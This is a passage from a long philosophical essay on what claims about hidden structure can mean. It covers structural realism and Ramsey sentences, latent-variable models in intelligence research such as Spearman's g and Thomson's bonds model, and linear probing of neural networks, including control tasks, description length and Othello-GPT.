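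This is awkward for structural realism, the view that through science we can know the structure of the unobserved world but not its nature. John Worrall defended this view in 1989 using the history of optics. Augustin Fresnel believed light was a vibration in an ether, which does not exist, but his equations survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. Worrall and Elie Zahar later held that the Ramsey sentence of such a theory expresses what the theory gets right.

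Structural realists meant belief in a theory's Ramsey sentence to go further than Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only at empirically adequate theories. A theory is empirically adequate if what it implies about observable things is true or, more precisely, if it has a model that all the phenomena fit inside. A constructive empiricist can use atomic theory to predict what instruments will show and remain agnostic about atoms. By Ketland's theorem, a structural realist who believes only the Ramsey sentence adds nothing to this except a belief about how many unobserved objects there are. Frigg and Votsis point out that even this number may be vague, because most theories have models of several sizes.

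Zahar replied that a Ramsey sentence implies generalisations, such as "all copper is denser than water", which go beyond any list of observations. That is true, but as Frigg and Votsis argue, it misses the point, because even some instrumentalists believe generalisations about observable things, and the dispute is about unobservable things.

### Mixed predicates and the epsilon operator

Ketland admits that his way of dividing up relations is artificial. It splits "part of" into three relations, one between a thumb and a hand, another between a blood cell and a thumb, and a third between a molecule and a blood cell. Pierre Cruse objected in 2005 that we understand a word like "larger than" from observation even when we apply it to molecules, so the Ramsey sentence should keep it.

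Ketland shows that this changes the theorem only slightly. The Ramsey sentence is now true if and only if the theory has a full model that is correct about the mixed relations as well as the observational ones. Claims about relations that hold only among unobserved objects still add only a constraint on how many such objects there are, and he concludes that the reply achieves little.

That seems fair for physics, where the relations that interest the structural realist are mostly the ones replaced by variables. For a network, the theorem does not make such claims trivial, but it does imply that their content depends on which words they keep. The theory of P and Q keeps all its relational words and uses variables only for the two states. Likewise, if the lamp theory keeps "sets off" in its ordinary causal sense, the three distant electrons no longer make it true, because none of them sets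 off another.

Carnap put theoretical terms back by defining them with the epsilon operator. In *Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem*, Gogianu finds that this helps, because it lets one formally stipulate non-structural constraints, but that it still does not single out the objects. The operator selects from whatever fits, so if distant electrons fit the description of the triggers, "trigger" may name those electrons. Carnap could perhaps accept this, since he wanted to be neutral between realism and instrumentalism, but a structural realist cannot.

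### Natural and causal relations

A more direct reply is to exclude arbitrary lists, so that the Ramsey sentence becomes "there are natural relations such that …". Carnap tried something similar in 1928. He wanted to define a basic relation purely by its structure, but noticed that swapping the objects around produces other relations with the same structure. He therefore required the relation to be "founded", meaning roughly that it is natural and that we can experience it, and proposed to treat foundedness as a concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman consider that absurd. In 1983 David Lewis suggested, more plausibly, that some relations are simply more natural than others, regardless of our theories.

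Ketland sees no other way to avoid the objection, but notes that the structuralist must then assume from the outset that nature comes divided into kinds. Stathis Psillos argues that this gives up structuralism, because we cannot tell which relations are natural without knowing more about them than their structure. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi also point out that properties scientists once thought fundamental have turned out to be combinations of several others. So a Ramsey sentence about natural properties might not survive the changes of theory that structural realism was meant to accommodate.

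Causal relations may be more promising. Ioannis Votsis suggests that Russell could have picked out relations in the physical world as the causes of particular relations among our perceptions. The right relation would then differ from its copies in how it is connected to us. Melia and Saatsi propose keeping expressions such as "lawfully correlated with" in the Ramsey sentence. This would exclude the electrons, since no law connects them with the lamps. Frigg and Votsis reply that it is unclear how to justify treating such expressions as basic vocabulary. This worry is serious for an account of all our knowledge of the physical world, but less so for a network, where researchers can test causal claims by intervention.

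### Dewar's argument

Dewar argues in *Ramsey equivalence* (2017) that the Ramsey sentence does not capture a theory's structural content, even if we may restrict its quantifiers to natural relations. If it did, two theories would have the same structural content exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. Dewar tests this consequence on pairs of very small theories.

If the quantifiers in Ramsey sentences range over all properties, theories count as equivalent too easily, because they need only agree on what can happen among observable things and on how many things there might be. Restricting the quantifiers to a list of privileged properties makes the supposedly structural content depend on vocabulary. For example, "something is F" and "something is not G" are the same theory in different words if "G" means "not F". Their Ramsey sentences are "there is a privileged property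 that something has" and "there is a privileged property that something lacks". If the only privileged property is one that everything has, the first is true and the second is false.

If we repair the test by adding every property that can be defined from those already on the list, so that "not F" is privileged if F is, it treats an empty theory and an informative one as equivalent. "Everything is P or not P" is trivial, whereas "every Q is R" could be false. Their Ramsey sentences are "there is a property that everything has or lacks" and "there are properties X and Y such that everything with X has Y". Both must be true, the second because X and Y can be the same property. Dewar doubts that further adjustments will help, because leaving out some definable properties tends to separate theories that differ only in wording.

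The repair may also remove the restriction altogether. If definitions can mention individual objects and be any length, "is a, or is b, or is c" defines a property, and so does any other list. Banning names for objects does not help if each object has a unique description, since one can list the descriptions instead. A network's activation patterns all have unique descriptions, because any two of them differ in at least one number.

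Dewar concludes that structural realists should specify when two theories share a structure and stop looking for a sentence that contains a theory's structure. One possible condition is that each theory can be translated into the other and translating back recovers the original.

This is a strong objection to equating structural content with a Ramsey sentence, but it does not show that restricted existence claims are empty. Dewar describes two miniature worlds with one object each, where the object has a privileged property in only one of them. The restricted Ramsey sentence is true in that world and false in the other, though both contain the same number of things. Someone who asks whether a network contains a certain state mainly needs a claim that could turn out false, and a restriction can provide one without giving a complete account of structure.

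### What a claim must add to structure

An existence claim about a network is almost empty unless it limits what can count as a realiser. Suppose a layer has four neurons, each either on or off. It has 16 possible activation patterns, which form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different sets. If any set counts as a state, then "some state of this layer occurs exactly when the first pair match" is true unless a matching and a non-matching input produce the same pattern, so the claim means only that the layer has kept the information. If a state can only be a single neuron being on or off, there are eight candidates, and the claim could easily be false.

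Saying that unidentified variables cause the output is not enough if there is no limit on what can count as a variable. A network that has memorised its answers can still have a layer with different patterns for the four combinations of matching and non-matching pairs. We can define P as the set of all patterns that follow a matching first pair, and Q as the set of all those that follow a matching last pair. Replacing the layer's whole pattern with one from a different combination will then change the output just as the theory of P and Q requires, but the sets fit because we assembled them that way.

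The limit also needs a justification that does not depend on the result. A researcher who finds no suitable neuron might try directions, then curved regions, then arbitrary sets, and would almost certainly succeed eventually. Researchers have some independent reason to look at directions, because a typical layer begins by computing weighted sums of the activations it receives. It can therefore respond to a direction immediately, but may need much more computation to respond to an arbitrary set of patterns. Psillos thought the structuralist could not have this kind of knowledge about the unobserved world, but researchers can have it about a network because they can read its weights.

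## What can data show about a latent variable before anyone knows what it is?

Psychologists who study intelligence have no weights to read. They limit what can count as a latent variable by making statistical assumptions about it, then check whether test scores show the pattern those assumptions imply.

### Local independence

The basic assumption is local independence, which means that the measured variables are unrelated among cases with the same value of the latent variable. If λ is a value of the latent variable and x₁, …, xₙ are values of the measured ones, then

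P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × … × P(xₙ | λ)

where P(… | λ) is a probability among cases with the value λ.

Suppose half the people in a group know French. They have a 90% chance of getting each of two vocabulary questions right, and the others have a 20% chance. Within each half, a person's two answers are independent. In the whole group, 55% of people get any given question right, so about 30% would get both right if the answers were independent. But 42.5% get both right, because a right answer to one question is evidence that the person knows French.

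Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, call this requirement the common cause criterion. For example, if fever and headaches tend to occur together, we look for a disease that causes both. Suppes and Zanotti warn that meeting the criterion does not end the search for causes, and their main theorem shows why.

### A latent variable that costs nothing

The theorem is that a finite set of two-valued variables has a latent variable that makes them locally independent if and only if they have a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values. If researchers have measured all the variables together, the frequencies they observed are already a joint distribution.

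Three neurons that are each on or off have eight possible combinations, such as (on, off, on). If the latent variable is the whole combination, it has eight values, each as probable as the combination it stands for. Fixing its value makes the state of each neuron certain. If the value is (on, off, on), that combination has probability 1, which is the product of the three separate probabilities, 1 × 1 × 1. Any other combination has probability 0, which is also the product of its three separate probabilities, because at least one of them is 0. The neurons are therefore locally independent.

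The other half of the proof starts from a latent variable that makes the neurons independent. For each value of the variable, we multiply the neurons' separate probabilities to get the probability of each combination. Averaging over the variable's values then gives a joint distribution.

In *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, Suppes, de Barros and Oas (1996) state the theorem for variables with any finite number of values and for continuous variables. They say that the latent variable in the proof has no physical content, and Suppes and Zanotti had already said that its artificial character severely limits its scientific interest. As with Newman's objection, the claim is true because we can construct what it posits from the cases themselves. If "accounts for" means only local independence, then "something hidden accounts for the way these three neurons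 vary together" is true of any three neurons.

### Bell's inequalities

The theorem can rule out a latent variable only when there is no joint distribution, so the variables must be ones that nobody can measure all together. In one such case from physics, two experimenters, far apart, each receive one of a pair of particles and choose one of two measurements, each with a result of +1 or −1. Call the results A or A′ on one side and B or B′ on the other. Suppose that a hidden variable sets the probabilities on each side regardless of the choice made on the other, that the two sides' results are independent given this variable, and that the variable does not itself depend on the choices. The four results then have a joint distribution, although nobody sees more than one result per side. For any values of the four results, AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ equals A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′). This is always 2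 or −2, because B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so its average must lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to about 2.83 for suitable particles and measurements. According to *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018), in 2015 three groups carried out the first experiments free of the main avoidable loopholes, one of them with electrons 1.3 km apart, and found violations of such limits.

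These experiments rule out every hidden variable that meets the conditions, including those nobody has thought of. The limit is one of eight, which differ in where the minus sign goes and in whether they are upper or lower bounds. Halliwell (2014), in *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem*, proves that a joint distribution exists if the measured probabilities respect all eight. It is less clear which physical principle the experiments refute. Luc (2025), in *What are the bearers of hidden states?*, points out that the derivation does not use Bell's own principle of local causality, and that how the two are connected depends on where one assumes the hidden states are.

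No test of this kind could rule out a latent variable behind a network's activations, because researchers can record every activation in the same run, so the activations always have a joint distribution.

### Restrictions that data can contradict

Data can refute a claim about a latent variable in a network or a mind only if the claim restricts the variable further, for example by limiting how many values it can take. Four two-valued measurements have 16 possible combinations, and a latent variable with one value for each combination can always make the measurements independent given its value. The claim that a single yes-or-no variable makes all four independent is much easier to refute. Nine probabilities describe such a model completely: how often the latent variable is "yes", and how often each of the four measurements is "yes" for each value of the latent variable. Describing an arbitrary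 joint distribution takes 15, so most joint distributions do not fit the model.

Another way is to restrict how the latent variable affects the measurements. Suppose two judges each approve or reject a series of films, and both approve equally often. Someone proposes that the films have a hidden quality such that, at any level of it, the verdicts are independent and both judges are equally likely to approve. Suppes and colleagues state a theorem that such a quality exists if and only if the correlation between the verdicts is not negative. Such a quality rules out a negative correlation because, if each judge approves films at a given level with probability p, both approve the same film with probability p², and the average of p² over all films cannot be less than the square of the average p. So if the judges agree less often than chance would predict, we can rule out such a quality without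 considering what it might be.

The restriction that psychologists have used most comes from Charles Spearman, who in 1904 proposed that a general factor of intelligence, g, underlies scores on many different tests. In the linear version, each score is a multiple of the factor plus a part of its own. With scores and factor on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, four tests might follow

x₁ = 0.8F + e₁, x₂ = 0.7F + e₂, x₃ = 0.6F + e₃, x₄ = 0.5F + e₄

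where the e terms are uncorrelated with F and with one another. The multipliers are called loadings. This is a weaker form of local independence, which concerns only correlations.

The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, such as 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the first two. The six correlations form three opposite pairs:

| Tests | Correlation | Other two tests | Correlation | Product |
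|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.168 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.48 | 2 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.168 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.40 | 2 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.168 |

The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once, so they would be equal whatever the loadings were. Spearman called the difference between two such products a tetrad difference, and took tetrad differences of about zero as evidence for a general factor. The differences can be nonzero. If the third and fourth tests both also depended on reading speed, for example, their correlation might rise to 0.50 and the first product to 0.28, and no single linear factor could then produce the correlations. Differences in real data are never exactly zero, so Spearman allowed for sampling error in *The Abilities of Man* (1927).

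We can also calculate the loadings from the correlations. For example, (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of the first loading. So if the model is right, we can find how strongly each test depends on the factor without knowing what the factor is. The only ambiguity is that we could reverse the factor's scale and the signs of all the loadings.

### Thomson's bonds

The tetrad test can rule out a single factor, but passing it does not show that the scores have a single cause. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) used dice to construct artificial test scores that had Spearman's pattern but no general factor. He concluded in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* that Spearman's cases were equally consistent with general ability and with its absence.

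In the later version of his model, the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds. He did not specify what they were, but allowed that some might be inherited and others learned. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a "richer" test draws on more of them.

To reproduce the correlations in the table, suppose there are 10,000 bonds, which vary independently from person to person and by equal amounts, and that a test score is the sum of the bonds it draws on. Let the four tests draw on 6,400, 4,900, 3,600 and 2,500 bonds. Chance will put about 64% of the second test's bonds in the first test as well, which makes 3,136 shared bonds. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

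3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

The last two tests share about 900 bonds, which gives a correlation of 900 / 3,000 = 0.30. The other four correlations also match, so the tetrad differences are zero apart from chance variation.

About 282 of the bonds will belong to all four tests, but the pattern does not depend on them. With twelve tests, three of each kind, we would expect fewer than one bond to belong to all twelve, and the correlations would still fit a single factor.

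Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson only restated Spearman's theory. Tredoux argues that the bonds are general intelligence divided into parts, since any bond can help with any test, and that a test's richness is the same as its loading on general intelligence. Tredoux concludes that Thomson was wrong to suggest that the laws of chance alone produce the pattern.

In Thomson's imaginary mind, the sum of each person's 10,000 separate bonds correlates 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with the four tests, and the tests are uncorrelated once we hold that sum fixed. The sum therefore fills the role of Spearman's factor, although nothing in that mind has to compute it or respond to it. "There is a variable with these loadings" is true only if the realiser can be a sum and doesn't have to be a single property that acts on all the tests.

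Correlations between test scores cannot settle whether the factor model or the bonds model is right. *Measuring mental capacity*, which shows how to fit a modern version of the bonds model, calls the two statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. A web notebook, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), suggests looking at people's expected scores instead. If there are fewer factors than tests, these scores must lie in a space with fewer dimensions than there are tests, whereas a model with more abilities than tests seems to impose no such limit. The notebook offers this only as an idea to try, and measurement error would blur the difference.

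### Factor indeterminacy

Even if Spearman was right and a single factor with exactly these loadings produces the scores, the four scores do not determine how much of that factor each person has.

The best estimate from a weighted sum of the scores is

F̂ = 0.48x₁ + 0.30x₂ + 0.20x₃ + 0.14x₄

The squared correlation between the factor and its best linear estimate, ρ², is the share of the factor's variance that the estimate captures. It equals S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of a²/(1 − a²) over the loadings a. Here S = 1.78 + 0.96 + 0.56 + 0.33 = 3.63, so ρ² is about 0.78.

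The other 22% of the variance belongs to a part of the factor, U, that is uncorrelated with every test. The model fixes how much U varies and nothing else about it. So if F̂ + U satisfies the equations, F̂ − U does too. Both have the right variance and the right correlation with each test, and both leave the tests uncorrelated once we fix them. They have F̂ in common and differ in the sign of U, so the correlation between them is

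ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1 ≈ 0.57

This is low for two versions of supposedly the same quantity. Suppose the estimate is 0.6 for John and 0.3 for Jane, and U is −0.4 for John and 0.2 for Jane. Jane has more of the factor in the first version (0.5 to 0.2), but John has more in the second (1.0 to 0.1). We could even produce a U by rolling dice for each person and adjusting the scale. Nobody would call the resulting variable intelligence, but it would satisfy the equations as well as any other.

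Adding more tests reduces the problem. With forty tests, ten for each of the four loadings, the lowest possible correlation between two versions rises to about 0.95. But this only works if the added tests measure the same factor as the first four, and a researcher who doesn't know what the factor is can choose them only by their correlations.

### Does the model need a real variable?

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that psychologists cannot consistently use the standard models and believe that the latent variable is a convenient fiction, a conclusion one might draw from the fact that so many variables satisfy the equations.

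Borsboom and colleagues distinguish two things that people call the latent variable. One is the symbol in the equations, which is purely mathematical. The other is the weighted sum of scores that researchers calculate and treat as an estimate. A person's IQ score isn't an estimate of a mathematical symbol, so it must estimate something else. They think this has to be a real property that exists whether or not anyone measures it.

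Their first reason is the direction of dependence in the model. In a reflective model, such as Spearman's, the scores depend on the latent variable, whereas in a formative model the latent variable depends on the measurements. Socioeconomic status fits a formative model because a rise in salary raises a person's status, not the reverse. Status can be just a summary of income, education and neighbourhood. Psychologists who use a reflective model for dominance evidently think that dominance exists before anyone fills in the questionnaire, and that it leads people to agree that they would make good military leaders.

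Their second reason is that the models allow for error. A psychologist who estimates that John is more intelligent than Jane can calculate the probability that the estimate is wrong. It can be wrong only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. The same goes for estimates of loadings, which are supposed to approach a true value. But because of factor indeterminacy, the equations and the scores do not supply such a fact. If there is one, it is because a particular property produced the scores, and the equations do not identify that property.

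Operationalists hold that the latent variable is just the weighted sum. Borsboom and colleagues answer that every set of questions would then have its own latent variable. A test with questions a and b could not measure the same thing as one with b and c, and adaptive testing, which gives people different questions but compares them on one scale, would make no sense. This argument is convincing against anyone who wants to keep the whole theory, but less so against someone who uses the sum only to predict, say, exam results. Borsboom and colleagues call such uses ad hoc, because a person who doesn't believe the model has no reason to take the weights from it. But that person doesn't need the model and can choose whichever weights predict best.

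A more sophisticated empiricist keeps the model but takes "the model is true" to mean only that it fits the observable scores. Borsboom and colleagues object that a model with one latent variable and another with two can fit all possible correlations equally well. Assuming one model would then mean the same as assuming the other, so one could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one. They admit that this need not trouble an empiricist who never believed in either.

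According to Peterson's *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Hood argued in 2013 that a reflective model is a hypothesis, and that proposing a hypothesis does not commit anyone to the existence of the things it posits. A psychologist can therefore fit Spearman's model while remaining agnostic about whether g exists. But Hood also thought that testing the model makes sense only if evidence could in principle justify belief in unobservable things.

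Hood seems right about commitment, since people take on a theory's commitments only when they accept the theory, but the disagreement with Borsboom and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Borsboom and colleagues argue about what a reflective model requires if it is true, and they count realism among the model's assumptions. A researcher could accept their arguments and still use the model without believing any of it.

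Peterson agrees with Hood about commitment but rejects even the requirement that such evidence be possible. Different models can fit the same data, so if fit justified belief in what a model posits, it would justify inconsistent beliefs. For example, Borsboom and colleagues note that a model with five continuous factors implies the same means, variances and correlations as a model with six distinct types of people. The "Big Five" dimensions of personality could therefore equally be six personality types, judging by correlations alone. Peterson's argument seems decisive against inferring a latent variable's nature from fit alone. It is weaker against Hood, who required only that some evidence could in principle justify the belief. Such evidence might come from experiments or from features of the scores other than their correlations.

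Borsboom and colleagues also deny that a model's fit to the data proves that its latent variable exists. They cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated the results as answers to test questions. These answers fit a standard model of ability perfectly.

### Differences among people and processes within one person

Even if g is real, it may not be something inside each person's head. Psychologists usually fit these models to the scores of many people who each took a test once. According to Borsboom and colleagues, such data can support the claim that differences in intelligence cause differences in scores, but not the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused Einstein's answers.

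They imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence (g) is not one of these steps, and someone else with the same level of g might reach the answer by different steps or fail for different reasons. In this sense, g describes how people differ, and the model contains no information about how any one person produces an answer.

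A factor found across people need not be present in most of them. Borsboom and colleagues report simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which each simulated person had a different structure, some with one factor, some with two, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the population very well, even when most of its members had some other structure. To learn about one person, researchers would have to measure that person repeatedly and analyse how the scores vary together over time.

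Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some of its members. If g causes differences in scores, then changing John's intelligence should change his score. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replies that a position on g can be read as only a position relative to other people. If John is one standard deviation above the mean, we can move him down to the mean either by changing him or by making everyone else more intelligent. The second intervention lowers his value of g and his relative score without changing him. Borsboom argues only that the model does not exclude this reading. He does not recommend it, and admits that it makes little sense of research into the neural basis of personality.

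The same distinction applies to networks. If one factor fits the scores of fifty language models on the same set of tasks, it describes how the models differ, but it is no evidence that any of them contains a corresponding state. Recording one network's activations on thousands of inputs is more like measuring one person on many occasions, so a factor that fits those activations does describe how that network varies. The factor might still be a sum of many small causes, as in Thomson's model, and later layers might not use that sum.

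## Does reading a variable out of the activations show that the network encodes it?

A factor model finds a variable that fits how the activations vary together, and the researcher then works out what it is. With a probe, the researcher first chooses a variable, such as whether the first pair match, and then tries to read it from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry the variable's value in some form. But a network encodes a variable only if its later layers also use it, and a probe does not examine those layers.

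### How a linear probe works

The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs it on many inputs, and records the activations h at one layer along with the correct label for each input. The simplest probe is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

P(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

A is a table of weights with one row for each possible label y, and b contains one constant for each label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the only labels are "match" and "no match", the probe divides activation space with a flat boundary, so a successful probe also gives a direction in that space, perpendicular to the boundary.

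Training adjusts A and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P over the correct labels. The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, counts a probe as successful if its average loss on the new inputs is below some threshold.

### The information argument

A more powerful probe, such as a network with several layers of its own, can often read more from the same activations. Many researchers distrust such probes because the probe might learn the task itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reply that if we are asking how much information the activations contain, we should use the best probe we can train. They measure the information that activations R carry about a label T as

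I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected loss can never be lower than H(T | R), so each probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one.

Pimentel and colleagues then prove that we know the answer before training any probe. A network computes its activations from the input S, and computation cannot add information about the label, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two inputs produce the same activations, we could in principle recover the input from the activations, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) as well, and the two quantities are equal. They prove this for BERT, a language model, but the argument applies to any network that gives different inputs different activations.

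The sixteen numbers that enter the same-or-different network determine whether the first pair match. Any layer that keeps different inputs distinct therefore contains that information, even in an untrained network with random weights, though it may be hard to decode. Saying that a layer contains the information is a weak claim because the same is true of the raw input.

A successful probe shows that the layer it reads has kept the information needed to recover the variable. Layers can lose such information by giving different inputs the same activations. For example, if a layer carries only the number of matching pairs, no probe can reliably recover which pair matched.

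Pimentel and colleagues accept that researchers who prefer simple probes may be interested in how easily information can be extracted, but they knew of almost no attempt to define this rigorously. Their own experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, as sources of information about parts of speech. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, because the word being processed can be identified from BERT's activations. The negative results arose because probes are trained on limited data and may fail to extract information that is there.

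### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. They trained probes on activations from the language model ELMo to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in English sentences. For a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "ran" might be labelled an adjective in every sentence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

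| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 units learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech.

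However, the control task isolates the probe less cleanly than Hewitt and Liang intended. A random tag depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word also determine its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which seemed to make it the least selective one tested, but the paper's other comparisons suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be bad at memorising, given that learning a language involves memorising words. Selectivity seems more useful as a measure of how much easier the real labels are to learn than arbitrary ones. Low selectivity weakens the evidence from a probe but does not show that the network lacks the variable.

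### Description length and untrained networks

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty more directly. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first batch uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If there are K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first batch, the total length is

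L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the correct labels in the next.

For example, 1,000 labels of "match" or "no match" take 1,000 bits uncompressed. If a probe trained on the first 100 labels gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on each of the other 900, those 900 take about 13 bits, for a total of about 113. A probe that has to memorise each case and can only guess at new ones saves nothing.

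On ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the code was much shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on this layer with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the code was never shorter for the random tags.

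Another check keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. If researchers can read a variable equally well from both networks, the trained network did not learn it. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word representations. The information argument makes this less surprising, since random weights can mix in the surrounding words without erasing the word itself.

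Description length usually separates trained networks from randomised ones better than accuracy does. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment, the code length was 192 kilobits for the first layer of trained ELMo and 294 for a randomised version, although the probes' accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%. But when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, a second way of calculating the length gave the randomised network a slightly shorter code at the second layer (54.3 kilobits against 56.8). Even a very short code shows only that the variable was easy for the probe to learn.

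### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard baseline in their 2026 survey, and recent papers adapt the labels to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying those activations into another run will succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

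*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that must track a changing state, such as whether a running count is odd or even. Its control gives each sequence the entire series of labels from another sequence, so the labels still change realistically over time. On the odd-or-even task, control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

That is strong evidence against memorisation, but the probe may still be reading something other than the intended variable, because a control tests only for the shortcut its designer had in mind. In the same-or-different network, for instance, a probe for whether two items are equal could pass every such control while reading only whether their first numbers agree.

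### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a probe with nearly the right variable comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "A4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In the version that later researchers mostly studied, the games were made up of random legal moves, and the model had eight layers with 512 activations at each position. The model learned to predict legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

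Li and colleagues then used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Probes with a hidden layer did this well and linear probes did much worse, which suggested that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. But the list of moves determines the board, so by the information argument some probe was bound to succeed if the model kept different games distinct, and a probe with a hidden layer might compute part of the board itself. Li and colleagues therefore also intervened on the activations.

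Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that these labels are more natural because a player needs to know which discs are their own to find a legal move, and the rule is the same for both colours.

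The choice of labels matters because a disc's colour depends on whether two other variables match. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m = p. Suppose a linear probe could compute colour from m and p, with a score am + bp + c that is positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding them gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, and adding them gives c < 0. This is a contradiction, so no linear probe can compute colour from m and p, although a probe with a hidden layer can.

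Researchers thus had good grounds to accept that something in Othello-GPT tracked the board before anyone had described it correctly. The claim that some state carries the board held up when the labels changed, even though the claim that the model stores colours in a nonlinear code did not. A failed probe is weak evidence of absence when the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable. If Li and colleagues had tried only linear probes for colour, they might have concluded that the model did not represent the board.

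Later papers also disagree about how much the original experiments proved. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer model, which has little capacity to compute a game's flips one after another. Probe accuracy alone therefore would not show whether a model uses a single procedure to update the board after each move or many rules of thumb about particular squares.

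### Harding's three conditions

Machine-learning researchers often call any set of activations a "representation", as Williams and colleagues note. Harding has a stricter sense in mind and proposes three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
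3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She intends these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

A probe can establish only that activations carry information about a property. In Harding's account, they do so if and only if someone can find a successful probe for that property. Because the probe has to work on new inputs, its success shows that there is a regularity later layers could use.

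To show that the network uses the information about the first pair, we have to remove that information, leave everything else in the activations alone, and check whether the network's answers get worse. A probe cannot show this, since it would score just as well on a direction that every later layer ignored. Probes can still help to design the intervention. We do not know how the later layers read the variable, so Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins for them, and suggests keeping these probes linear and as small as possible. The next layer's own weighted sums could pick out whatever a linear probe can read, which is a better reason to prefer simple probes than the worry that a complex one will learn the task.

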